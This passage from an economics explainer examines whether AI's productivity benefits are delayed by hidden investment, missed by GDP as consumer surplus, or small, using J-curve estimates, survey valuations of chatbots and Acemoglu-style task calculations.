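The firm with $10 million of computers had a market value of $130 million. Suppose a stock-market boom raises its value to $180 million while nothing inside the firm changes. The same calculation now gives a multiplier of 8, and the estimate of hidden capital rises from $20 million to $70 million. An overvalued firm therefore looks the same as one that has reorganized successfully. The draft's year-by-year estimates for R&D move substantially with the general level of share prices. Some of that movement may be real, since a trained workforce is worth more when demand is strong, but the estimates can also fall in a crash even though workers are as well trained as before.

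High share prices can also reflect market power. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the main parts of the AI hardware industry as oligopolies, in which a few firms earn high profits and are protected by large barriers to entry. Investors value a chip designer partly for what it can charge its customers, and the J-curve method would count some of that value as hidden capital. The method also can't separate hidden assets from adjustment costs. If competitors would lose a lot of output while installing the same equipment, a firm's working equipment is worth more than its purchase price, and λ includes this premium.

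Even accurate share prices are forecasts. Investors who expect AI to transform the economy will pay more for AI firms, and an economist using those prices will find more hidden capital. Citing this capital as evidence that the benefits are coming would be circular. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a technology should not count as general-purpose unless investment in it creates significant hidden capital. This test is sensible in a calm market, but any fashionable technology would pass it in a bubble.

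The draft also outlines a way to estimate the multiplier without share prices. If the formula is right, measured TFP growth should be unusually low where investment is growing faster than the capital stock, and unusually high where it is growing more slowly. The strength of this relationship would indicate the size of the multiplier. Periods of high measured growth would be more informative, because a failed technology also uses up workers' time at first but brings no later rebound.

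Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the share-price method to listed firms in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2006 and 2020. They found that official figures understated US TFP growth by up to 1.4 points a year because of software. With R&D and organizational capital included, the understatement reached 1.6 points in 2019. The published J-curve paper found a peak of 0.7 points for US software after 2006. The errors were much smaller in the other four countries. Bounfour and colleagues think that European and Japanese firms depend on software written in the US and have been reluctant to pay for large reorganizations. This agrees with the research showing that American-owned firms in Europe got more out of the same technology than their rivals.

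The paper estimates its own multiplier for software, but it had to approximate how much software each firm owned by multiplying the firm's total assets by the average share of software in its industry. Two insurers of the same size therefore get almost the same amount of software, even if one still works on paper. Some of the estimated multipliers, including those for software in France and Japan, were below 1. Taken literally, this would mean investors valued the software at less than it cost. Bounfour and colleagues treated these low values as anomalies and replaced them with the average for all five countries, but accepted high multipliers as signs of hidden capital. They report that setting the low values to 1 instead did not change their conclusions. The choice still shows that the method leans strongly toward finding hidden investment.

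The US may also look different because American share prices rose much faster than European ones in the 2010s. If optimism or market power caused part of that gap, the method would count hidden capital in the US that did not exist.

The later part of the J is also mostly missing. US TFP growth stays understated for almost the whole period that Bounfour and colleagues examine. The clearest full J is for organizational capital in the United Kingdom, where TFP growth was understated by as much as 0.8 points, then overstated after 2018. American firms may have kept starting new rounds of investment before the old ones matured. But the data would also show a long dip without a rebound if much of the hidden capital were an artifact of high share prices.

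### What the national accounts record

How much this matters for AI depends on which spending the accounts already include. Countries compile GDP according to the System of National Accounts, an international standard last revised in 2025. Even before that revision, statisticians counted servers, data centers, R&D and most software as investment, including software that firms write for themselves. If a bank pays its own programmers to build a fraud detector, their work counts as investment. Investment in this kind of software came to $97 billion in the US in 2024, according to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* series.

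The 2025 revision extends this treatment to data. According to an International Monetary Fund presentation, the new standard has a category for data and databases and lists AI separately as a type of computer software. Data counts as an asset only if its owner uses it in production for more than a year. A retailer's purchase records could qualify if the retailer uses them for years to predict demand.

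| Spending on AI | Treatment in the national accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Servers, chips and data centers | Investment |
| Software that a firm buys outright or writes itself | Investment; the 2025 standard shows AI separately |
| R&D, including much of the work of developing models | Investment |
| Data that a firm collects for its own use | Formerly a running cost; investment under the 2025 standard |
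| Subscriptions to AI services | Running cost |
| Staff training, reorganization and new work processes | Running cost |

The US so far has only experimental estimates of data as a capital asset. BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* reports that the new treatment would have raised average US growth between 2002 and 2024 by about 0.07 percentage points a year, and the contribution of information technology to growth by about a third. But TFP growth would have been slightly lower, because data adds to output when firms collect it and to inputs when they use it, and the second effect was larger over these years. Leaving data out of the accounts therefore slightly overstated productivity growth, as happens in the later phase of a J-curve.

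The revision does not help measure the training and reorganization that matter most to the delay view. *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence*, an OECD working paper by Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), divides AI investment in the European Union into skills, R&D, data and equipment, and other intellectual property. Bounfour and colleagues note that skills make up the largest share. In the statistics, an insurer that spends $1 million on new servers and $3 million on training its staff to use them appears to have invested $1 million.

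When a law firm subscribes to an AI service, the payment counts as output of the AI company and as a cost of the law firm, so it adds nothing to GDP unless the law firm produces more or charges more. This is correct if the service is used up within the year. But if the firm spends its first year with the service writing templates and review procedures that it will keep using, some of that year's spending has built a lasting asset that the accounts don't record.

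Researchers have estimated some of the categories missing from the official accounts. The Standard's *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level* reports that the World Intellectual Property Organization found that investment in organizational capital grew by 4.9% a year in real terms between 2013 and 2023. After a decade of steady growth at that rate, the stock would be growing about as fast, and the formula would give an error close to zero. However, the figures stop in 2023, when few firms had used generative AI for more than a year, so they would not include any burst of reorganization since then.

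### A rough calculation for AI

In the 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated how much hidden investment in AI it would take to explain the slow growth of the 2010s. US real GDP grew by 2.17% a year between 2010 and 2017, down from 2.72% between 2000 and 2007. The difference of 0.55 percentage points was worth $107 billion in 2017. Estimates of companies' recorded investment in AI ranged from $26 billion to $39 billion, so explaining the slowdown would have required between $2.70 and $4.10 of hidden investment for each recorded dollar. They considered this ratio plausible for 2017, since the estimate for computers was $12, but not for earlier years, when firms had invested much less in AI.

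Repeating this calculation for 2025 gives only an illustration, because the accounts still have no total for AI investment and growth in software spending has to stand in for it. US software investment rose by 11% in 2025, from $772 billion to $858 billion in 2017 prices, according to BEA's *Real gross domestic product* series. Software has become cheaper since 2017, and BEA's *Private fixed investment* series puts the 2024 figure at $693 billion in current prices, so the 11% increase was worth about $77 billion. With GDP at roughly $30 trillion, 0.55% is $165 billion. If AI accounted for the entire increase in software spending, each extra dollar spent would have to come with about $2.10 of unrecorded investment to hide that much growth. If AI accounted for half the increase, the amount would be about $4.30.

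The calculation includes the assets that firms were building but leaves out the other half of the formula, the assets they were already using. This makes the numbers look easier to reach than they are. The omission mattered little in 2017, when firms had hardly any AI capital, but software is an old technology and firms already have a large stock of it. Software investment had been growing by about 10% a year since 2021. If software loses a third of its value each year, the stock grew by roughly 9% in 2025.

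With a multiplier of 3 and software at 2.5% of GDP, the hidden output adds 2 × 0.025 × 0.11, or 0.55 percentage points, to growth. The hidden inputs account for 2 × 0.025 × 0.09, or 0.45 points. The statistics would therefore understate TFP growth by only about 0.1 points. With a multiplier of 10, they would understate it by about 0.45 points. Software alone could lead to a large understatement only if the multiplier is near the high end of the estimates.

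The error for AI could be larger, because AI investment has grown much faster than software investment as a whole. Carpinelli and colleagues report that US purchases of computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. That growth slowed each quarter, while the stock of equipment increased. Once the stock grows as fast as investment, the understatement from hardware will end, even if spending is at a record high. Syverson thinks it is too early to say where AI is on its J-curve, and notes that for earlier technologies the understatement could last well over a decade.

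The older multipliers may also be a poor guide because many firms now rent their computing power. An insurer in the 1990s usually bought its own computers, so its market value reflected both the machines and the work it had reorganized around them. An insurer that adopts AI in 2026 may rent it from a cloud company, so the machines are on the cloud company's books while the reorganized work is at the insurer. An economist who compared each firm's market value with the computers it owns would miss the value of the insurer's reorganized work, and would credit the cloud company's machines with any profit from renting them out.

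## The case that benefits are here but uncounted

Someone who asks a free chatbot to explain a medical bill might once have paid an adviser, spent an evening on the phone or given up. Some economists think that millions of such uses already make people better off, and that the figures are weak partly because GDP leaves these benefits out. The benefits go straight to users, whereas the unrecorded investment behind the J-curve builds assets for firms.

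Even economists who expect only moderate growth from AI accept part of this case. Moll and Imas (2026) answer "probably not" to the question in their title, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, but add that GDP may miss part of what people gain.

Much of AI's benefit outside work is saved time. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of Americans' browsing records, found that households that adopted ChatGPT spent as much time as before on productive websites and more time on online leisure. But browsing records show where people spent their time better than they show what people accomplished, and it isn't obvious that more online leisure improves people's lives.

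The evidence on benefits at work is more mixed. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) concludes that workers have so far benefited mostly in ways other than pay, such as leisure and more time for tasks they find fulfilling. But relatively few workers were clearly more satisfied when they considered both their time and their tasks. For example, someone whose AI tool takes over the interesting part of the job may save an hour a day but enjoy the remaining work less.

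### How a free service can lower GDP

Suppose 1,000 people each pay a translator $50 a year, and the translations are worth $70 to each of them. GDP includes the $50,000 they spend, and they get $20,000 of consumer surplus. Then a free AI assistant starts doing the job equally well. Spending on translation falls to zero and consumer surplus rises to $70,000. GDP falls by $50,000, although the customers have the same translations and an extra $50 each.

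The effect on the whole economy depends on what the translators do next. If the customers spend their savings on restaurant meals and the translators find jobs in restaurants, GDP returns to its old level, and people also have the free translations. If the translators find no other work, GDP stays lower and their loss offsets much of the customers' gain. Consumer surplus rises by $50,000 in both cases, so it is a poor guide to whether society is better off.

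*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example. People who used to buy a camera and a basic phone now buy a smartphone for the price of the basic phone, so GDP falls by the price of the camera and consumer surplus rises by the same amount. If statisticians treated the smartphone as a better phone at the same price, they would record a price cut, and real GDP would not fall. But BLS only began adjusting phone prices for such features in January 2018, more than ten years after the first iPhone.

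### The price of light

Price indexes miss improvements like the smartphone's camera because they track the prices of products rather than what the products do for people. The economist William Nordhaus showed how large the error can be. In the mid-1990s he burned firewood and a Roman oil lamp beside a light meter to work out what light had cost at different times. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, 60 hours of gathering and chopping wood would produce as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By 1900, the pay for 60 hours of work bought ten days of light from one of Edison's bulbs. By 1990 it bought ten years of light, and a few years later compact fluorescent bulbs raised that to 52 years.

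The price of light fell by a factor of about 500,000, far more than official inflation figures suggest. A price index might track candles until people stop buying them, and then track bulbs. It can record every change in the price of each and still miss the drop in the cost of light when a household switches from candles to bulbs.

Statistical agencies also tend to be late in adding new products to price indexes. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) notes that video recorders and cell phones entered the US consumer price index about a decade after they appeared, when their prices had already fallen by about 80%. The same could happen with AI, and an index could also miss improvements in AI products it already includes. If a subscription stays at $20 a month from one year to the next while the model behind it becomes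 far more capable, an index that treats it as the same product will show no change in price, and the improvement won't be counted as a gain in output.

### Paying people to give up a service

A free service has no price for statisticians to correct, so economists have asked users how much money they would need to go without it. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) used real payments and found that the median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month.

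In the Facebook experiment described in the GDP-B paper, researchers offered each of 2,885 American users a single amount of money to stay off Facebook for a month. They chose each offer at random from twelve amounts between $1 and $1,000. Participants were told that the researchers would carry out the choice of one person in every 200 and could check whether that person logged in. Since nobody could bargain for a higher offer, participants had no reason to exaggerate. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to draw a demand curve, and estimated from it that the median user valued a month of Facebook at $42. More than a fifth of users valued it at over $1,000.

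These answers measure consumer surplus directly. A person who gives up a paid service also stops paying for it, so the compensation they ask for equals the service's benefit to them minus its price. A free service has no price to subtract, so the compensation equals the whole benefit.

GDP-B adds such benefits to GDP (the B stands for "benefits"). In the simplest version of the calculation, the paper multiplied the median value of Facebook to users, $506 a year, by 202 million users to get $102 billion, and added this to US GDP for 2017. It added nothing for 2003, before Facebook existed. This raised total growth between 2003 and 2017 from 28.8% to 29.5%, or by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

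A second version estimates what people gained when Facebook became available. This requires a reservation price, the price at which nobody would use it. The paper's preferred figure is $2,152 a year, which adds 0.11 points to annual growth, but the calculation leaves out the $1 and $1,000 offers. Including them raises the reservation price to $8,126 and the addition to growth to almost 0.4 points. Because two of the twelve offers change the result this much, the second version can show only that the benefit was probably larger than zero and smaller than the slowdown in growth that economists were trying to explain.

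### Estimates for generative AI

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson published the first estimate of consumer surplus from generative AI in the Wall Street Journal in August 2025. They put the US surplus at $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for four leading providers, according to an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). They reached the $97 billion by multiplying an average value of $98 a month by 82 million users and twelve months. The blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) calculates that the surplus was about 0.33% of US GDP.

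Accounts of the survey behind the $98 differ. Collis's slides about the research describe a survey of 2,000 users at the end of 2024. The later paper attributes the same average to July 2025. The only December 2024 survey it mentions had 502 respondents, whose median answer was 52 cents.

That later paper is the fullest source. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether, for a payment, they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500. The paper used 1,491 responses from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026, and took the number of users from separate research on adoption.

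| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | about $3 | about $11 |
| Adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The newest figure is $183 billion for July 2026, from *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that tracks the results. Value per user fell slightly after March, so the increase came from new users.

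The July 2026 figure is about 0.6% of US GDP, but for growth, the change matters more than the level. Consumer surplus rose by $67 billion in a year, or about 0.2% of GDP, so counting it in GDP would have raised growth that year by roughly 0.2 percentage points. This is a substantial contribution from one kind of product, but too small to turn a weak year into a boom.

Even this estimate depends on a minority of users. The Facebook calculation used the median so that extreme answers would not dominate, whereas the AI estimate uses the average. If every AI user had the median value for March 2026, total surplus would be about $16 billion, less than a tenth of the published figure. The average is the right choice in principle, because total surplus is the sum of everyone's benefits. But about 12% of respondents refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average,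 or roughly half. The true average could be much higher if many of them would also refuse $5,000, or lower if some of them didn't take the question seriously.

The paper also argues that users receive most of the value of AI, since worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was forecast to be only about $14.2 billion in 2025. That forecast dates from July 2025, so it is a weak basis for comparison with a 2026 survey. The paper cites another finding by Nordhaus, that innovators kept only around 3% of the total benefits of major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

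### What the answers may miss

Nobody in the AI surveys gave up a chatbot or received any money, so respondents had less reason to answer carefully than those in the Facebook experiments. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that any bias is probably similar in each survey, which makes the increase over time more reliable than the totals. They also give reasons why the totals could be too low, including the $500 cap and the AI that people use inside search engines and other products without thinking of it.

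Some of the surplus may already be in GDP. Almost half the respondents in March 2026 used AI for work, and they valued it more than the others did. A freelance designer who earns an extra $300 a month with AI would want at least that much to give it up, but the $300 is already part of recorded income. Adding the full amount the designer would want to GDP would count the $300 twice.

The answers also depend on what else is available. If a free advice forum closed because most of its members had moved to chatbots, the remaining members would ask for more money to give up their chatbots. The surveys would record a larger benefit from AI, even though the closure had made those people worse off.

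A deeper problem is that people may want things that do not benefit them. A high value in these surveys is therefore good evidence that people would miss a service, but weaker evidence that it has improved their lives. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that such surveys take people's preferences as given, even if the product has shaped or manipulated them. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay might demand a lot of money to stop because they have not learned to write without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list "digital addiction" and loss of expertise among the effects that their estimate leaves out.

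### The earlier debate about missing output

Economists debated a similar question about smartphones, search engines and social media after US productivity growth slowed in 2004. Some suspected the slowdown was largely an illusion, because so much of what people enjoyed had become free. Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that if growth had continued at its earlier pace, annual output would have been at least $3 trillion higher. Uncounted benefits would have to be about that large to explain the whole slowdown.

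The estimated uncounted benefits of the internet were too small to explain the productivity slowdown. In a 2016 draft, Syverson used a more cautious figure of $2.7 trillion for the output lost to the slowdown, or $8,400 for every American, and reviewed attempts to value the internet. Most produced totals below $150 billion. The largest, which counted all the time people spent online and valued it generously, came to $842 billion, less than a third of the lost output. By comparison, the 2026 estimate for generative AI is a little over $500 per American.

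Syverson also compared 30 countries. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of them, but the size of the slowdown had no clear relationship to the share of households with broadband or the share of the economy made up of digital industries. If free digital services were hiding growth, the countries that used them most should have had the largest apparent slowdowns. He also found that the American industries that make computers, software and telecommunications services could account for all the missing output only if their real output had grown about six times as much as the statistics recorded.

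Byrne and colleagues reached the same conclusion by trying to correct the statistics. They found large errors, including price indexes that understated improvements in computers. But the errors mattered just as much before 2004, when the US made more of this equipment. Correcting them raised measured growth both before and after 2004, and made the slowdown in labor productivity slightly larger. Productivity growth also slowed in retail, wholesale and manufacturing, where output is relatively easy to measure.

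Byrne and colleagues also objected to adding free services to productivity figures at all. Someone who watches online videos is combining a service with their own free time, much as a parent does when playing soccer with a child. Both activities are valuable, but neither means that businesses are producing more per hour. By one estimate that valued people's time, free digital services were worth an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, while productivity growth had slowed by more than 1.75 points. Byrne and colleagues thought even the 0.3 points belonged in a separate measure of welfare.

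Some leading supporters of the consumer surplus approach accept much of this. In the J-curve paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues agreed that uncounted benefits to consumers were important but probably too small to explain the slowdown.

The objections are weaker against the more modest claim that people already benefit from AI in ways GDP misses. Syverson himself wrote that consumer surplus in 2004 was probably substantial. But because uncounted benefits also existed before AI, they do not show that progress is faster than it used to be. Radio and television gave people years of free entertainment, and the GDP-B paper acknowledges that nobody measured what they were worth when they were new. Including the value of chatbots in growth for the 2020s, but not the value of television in growth for the 1950s, would make recent growth look better by comparison than it is.

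### Why the benefits may never appear

Benefits that are delayed while firms reorganize should eventually appear in the statistics, because a firm that reorganizes successfully has more to sell. But when AI answers a household's question for free, the answer leads to no later sale, so its benefit may still be missing from GDP in 2035.

Better price indexes can capture improvements in paid services, as the BLS now tries to do for phones, but even a perfect index would not bring free services into GDP. Paul Schreyer, the director of statistics at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has proposed that countries regularly publish separate accounts of what households produce and consume outside the market. The US already has one for unpaid work at home. Such accounts would show the benefits, but the main GDP and productivity figures would stay as they are.

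Uncounted benefits can also enter GDP for reasons that have little to do with welfare. If a company starts charging $20 a month for an assistant that used to be free, consumer spending rises, but the people who pay are $20 a month worse off. A jump in AI revenue could therefore mean that AI has become more useful, or only that users have started paying for what they already had.

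## The case that the benefits are small

The delay view and the view that benefits go uncounted both assume that AI's benefits are large. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) tested that assumption in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* by multiplying four numbers. He concluded that AI would raise US TFP by at most about 0.7% in total over ten years. An economy growing by 2% a year adds that much in about four months. At the US economy's present size, that gain would be worth roughly $200 billion a year, close to the estimate of what AI tools were worth to American users in mid-2026.

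### Share of tasks times saving per task

Acemoglu's calculation relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 2% of all costs in the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.2%. It makes no difference how ingenious the new method is. The formula has only two terms:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

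Acemoglu split each term in two. For every $1,000 of US output, the research he used implied that AI could affect tasks worth about $200. Firms would find AI profitable in 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves $46. Labor accounts for 53.5% of that, or $24.60. AI would cut this labor cost by 27%, saving about $6.60, or 0.66% of output.

Acemoglu has not changed his mind much. In a June 2026 interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he still expected firms to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term. He expected GDP to rise by 1% to 1.5%, more than TFP, because firms also invest in equipment. His estimate of the TFP gain was now 0.55%, which allows for the difference between the tasks in experiments and most real work. Researchers have mainly tested AI on well-defined tasks, where the context is clear and a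 good answer is easy to recognize.

Acemoglu accepts that automation can pay well, but only when the machine is much cheaper or better than the worker. Suppose an insurer spends $30 on labor for each claim, and AI would cost $28, including the cost of connecting it to the insurer's other systems. Automating every claim would change thousands of jobs and save less than 7%. For automation to bring very large gains, he told Lichtenberg, "we really, really need something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do), and he doubted that AGI was close.

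### The same formula with other numbers

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula and got a gain of 6.8% over ten years, ten times his estimate. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs. The last column of the table below gives estimates for mid-2026 from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), converted into the same terms.

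| | Acemoglu, ten-year forecast | Aghion and Bunel, ten-year forecast | Korinek and colleagues, mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 14% (tasks with significant AI use) |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 23% | 50% | 10% |
| Cost saving when AI is used | 27% | 40% | 26% to 36% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.2% to 0.3% so far |

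Nearly half of the tenfold gap comes from different estimates of the share of tasks AI can affect. Acemoglu took his 20% from research on whether language models could greatly reduce the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel preferred research that compared AI's abilities with those that jobs require, which put the US share at about 60%. That method counts more tasks, because an AI system can have an ability a job requires, such as reading comprehension, and still be unable to do the work.

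The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated what share of visual tasks US firms could profitably automate at the costs of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI never gets cheaper. Aghion and Bunel pointed out that the cost of computing had been falling by 22% a year. The study implied that, at that rate, firms could profitably automate about 50% of the tasks after ten years, or about 80% if costs halved every year.

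To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged two experiments and left out a third, in which programmers gained 56%, because he thought its task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it. Their estimates of the increase in annual TFP growth ranged from 0.07 percentage points, with all the lowest inputs they considered plausible, to 1.24, with all the highest. The formula is useful mainly for showing which assumption a forecast depends on.

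AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has made two of Acemoglu's inputs outdated. The 20% reflects what people in 2023 thought language models could help with, long before AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI will eventually be able to do all cognitive work, which employs 62% of US workers. The 23% was always likely to be too low for a ten-year forecast. It describes vision systems that a firm had to set up for one job, whereas many firms can now subscribe to a model that does hundreds. Raising only the 23% to 50% would increase Acemoglu's total to 1.4%, and also raising the 20% to 60% would increase it to 4.3%. His 27% saving has held up better, since it is still within the range that Korinek and colleagues take from field trials and leading firms.

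Actual use is still far below both forecasts. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI significantly for 14% of tasks, and only about a tenth of the times they did those tasks. Multiplying their figures gives a TFP gain of 0.2% to 0.3% so far. That would be too small to distinguish from ordinary noise in the statistics, though it would still be a third to nearly half of what Acemoglu allowed for the whole decade. The 14% is uncertain. It comes from records of how people use Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, whose research institute published the paper. It is probably too low, because cases where AI assists a person are given only half weight.

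In the paper's modest scenario for 2030, AI affects 20% of tasks and people use it 20% of the time. This raises TFP by 0.7%, the gain Acemoglu estimated, but several years earlier. In the extreme scenario, both shares are at least 50%, each use saves about 55%, and TFP is 13.4% higher. The dispute is now more about how widely people will use AI than about what it can do.

### What the formula leaves out

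Acemoglu's estimate covers existing tasks that people do and AI makes cheaper. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that he dismissed other sources of growth without good evidence. AI can improve work that machines already do, for example by replacing expensive quality-control equipment with a camera and a program. It can also create new tasks, as the computer created programming. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks would be valuable. He told Lichtenberg that AI would help workers most by letting them do things they could not do before, but he thinks the largest AI companies are offering something else.

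Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give another reason to think the sum is too small. A firm usually automates a task when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than a person would. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The 87% is rough, because they asked ChatGPT when each task was automated, a measurement they call "heroic". But if the pattern holds for AI, the saving in the first few years after a task is automated is a poor guide to the eventual benefit.

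Some omissions make the formula too optimistic. Aghion and Bunel warn that a few large firms already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs. They cite research suggesting that the dominance of companies such as Google and Amazon eventually discouraged new competitors and slowed growth after 2005. Those companies took years to dominate the internet economy, but they have dominated AI from the start.

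### Bottleneck tasks

Even if AI did its part of the work instantly, the rest would take just as long. Suppose a process takes 100 hours, and AI makes tasks that took 10 of those hours instant. The process now takes 90 hours, so output per hour rises by 11% (100/90 ≈ 1.11). If tasks that take half the time become instant, output per hour doubles but can rise no further, because the other 50 hours remain. Tasks are called bottleneck tasks if AI does not speed them up and they therefore limit the output of the whole process.

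If s is the share of time spent on the tasks that AI speeds up, and AI makes them k times as fast, output is multiplied by

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

When AI makes half the work ten times as fast, output rises by 82%. Making that half a hundred times as fast raises the gain only to 98%. Once AI has sped up the tasks it can do, even rapid further improvement can therefore have little effect on output.

Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". In their model, an economy with unlimited amounts of everything except one essential task can produce no more than that task allows. For example, Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer does the calculation at once, but a person still has to decide what to calculate.

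Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies the argument to software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy. If software became free and unlimited, the bottleneck formula would give a gain of about 2% (1/0.98). The article also reports an illustration by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The doubling in the simpler example assumes that everyone whose task becomes instant can move to the slow tasks. But an accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so the gain is smaller while displaced workers look for other work.

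History gives the skeptics some support. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1870s, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. None of these changed the long-run rate, and perhaps the economy needed all of them just to keep growing at 2%. If so, AI could be as important as electricity without raising growth above its usual rate. Jones and Tonetti simulated a future in which AI continues the automation of the past seventy years, and growth reached only 2.5% a year by 2075. In their other simulation, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth exploded, but not until about 2060.

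Bottlenecks alone do not make the benefits small, however. A doubling of output equals 35 years of growth at 2%. Arriving at Acemoglu's 0.7% also requires assuming that AI will affect few tasks or that firms will seldom use it. Firms can also remove some bottlenecks, as factory owners did when they rearranged their floors around electric motors. Jones expects large gains once AI and robots can do the great majority of tasks, so his argument is closer to the delay view than to Acemoglu's.

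### The cost of checking

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that the need to check AI's output creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Computers made it faster to calculate and to find, store and send information. A spreadsheet adds correctly even if someone typed in a wrong number, and an article found online is the same as the one in the library. AI produces the analysis or the legal brief itself, and it can make mistakes that look right. Checking for them takes much of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace.

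Frey calls the time spent checking AI output the "verification tax". Say an analyst needs five hours to write a report. An AI system drafts it in ten minutes, and the analyst then spends three hours checking the sources and reasoning. The report takes a little over three hours instead of five. A faster model could save at most another ten minutes. If checking took five hours, it would be faster for the analyst to write the report alone.

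He supports this with two experiments. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14% on average, in a job with standardized questions where a bad answer is easy to spot. Experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19% longer with AI tools, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Those tools date from early 2025, and AI has become much better at programming since, so the 19% is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The difference between easy-to-check and hard-to-check work is likely to last longer. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing with invented citations, which its own reviewers had missed and the opposing lawyers had found.

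Frey's argument has limits. Firms already check what people write. A partner would spend some time reading a junior lawyer's draft even without AI, so only the additional checking should be counted against AI's benefits. Software can also do some of the checking, for instance by running tests on new code. Computers had some of this problem too, since office workers in David's account lost time to file formats and technical support. The added checking is likely to remain greatest where only an expert can recognize a mistake and someone is legally responsible for it, as in medicine. It could even increase there if firms use AI for the first drafts that junior staff used to write, because fewer people would learn enough to check them.

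Frey thinks AI could bring broad gains if firms had audit trails, clear standards of care and ways to trace each claim to its source. He expects courts, insurers and regulators to take time to provide these, so his forecast is partly one of delay. Acemoglu's estimate covers only ten years, so it also leaves room for later gains. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* that Acemoglu told a Toronto conference in April that widespread automation would not happen in the next few years.

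### An excuse for any disappointing figure

Skeptics have a sharper complaint, which is that the delay view fits any productivity figure and so gives no reason to expect one outcome over another. Its supporters can cite rising productivity as a sign that AI is working, and can explain flat productivity by saying that firms are still reorganizing.

Besides their task-based estimate, Aghion and Bunel made a forecast from history, but its results depend on the starting date and the precedent chosen. They reasoned that electricity raised productivity about thirty years after its invention. Counting thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, they expected gains from AI "in the next few years". If they had counted from the image-recognition results of 2012, they would have expected the gains in about 2042. They estimated an extra 1.3 percentage points of growth a year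 if AI follows the precedent of European electrification, and 0.8 if it follows that of American information technology.

Electricity and computers are both technologies that succeeded. Supersonic passenger travel, which Concorde offered from 1976 to 2003, never transformed the economy, so nobody now studies it as an example of delayed benefits. Someone who looks only at electricity and computers will conclude that weak early figures tend to precede a boom. To know how often they do, one would also have to count the technologies that had weak early figures and stayed disappointing, and no one has a good list of those.

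Weak figures in the early years are therefore poor evidence for either side. Korinek and colleagues make this point about the labor market, where AI's muted effects so far could mean that the effects will stay small or that a much larger change has only just begun. But delay becomes a less convincing explanation the longer the figures stay weak. Suppose someone thinks "late" and "small" are equally likely, and expects weak figures after five years with a probability of 90% in either case. Seeing them should not change that person's mind. If the probability of weak figures after fifteen years is still 90% under "small" but only 30% under "late", seeing them then should cut the probability of "late" from 50% to 25%. Supporters of the delay view can answer the skeptics by committing to such predictions in advance.

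### How to tell late from small

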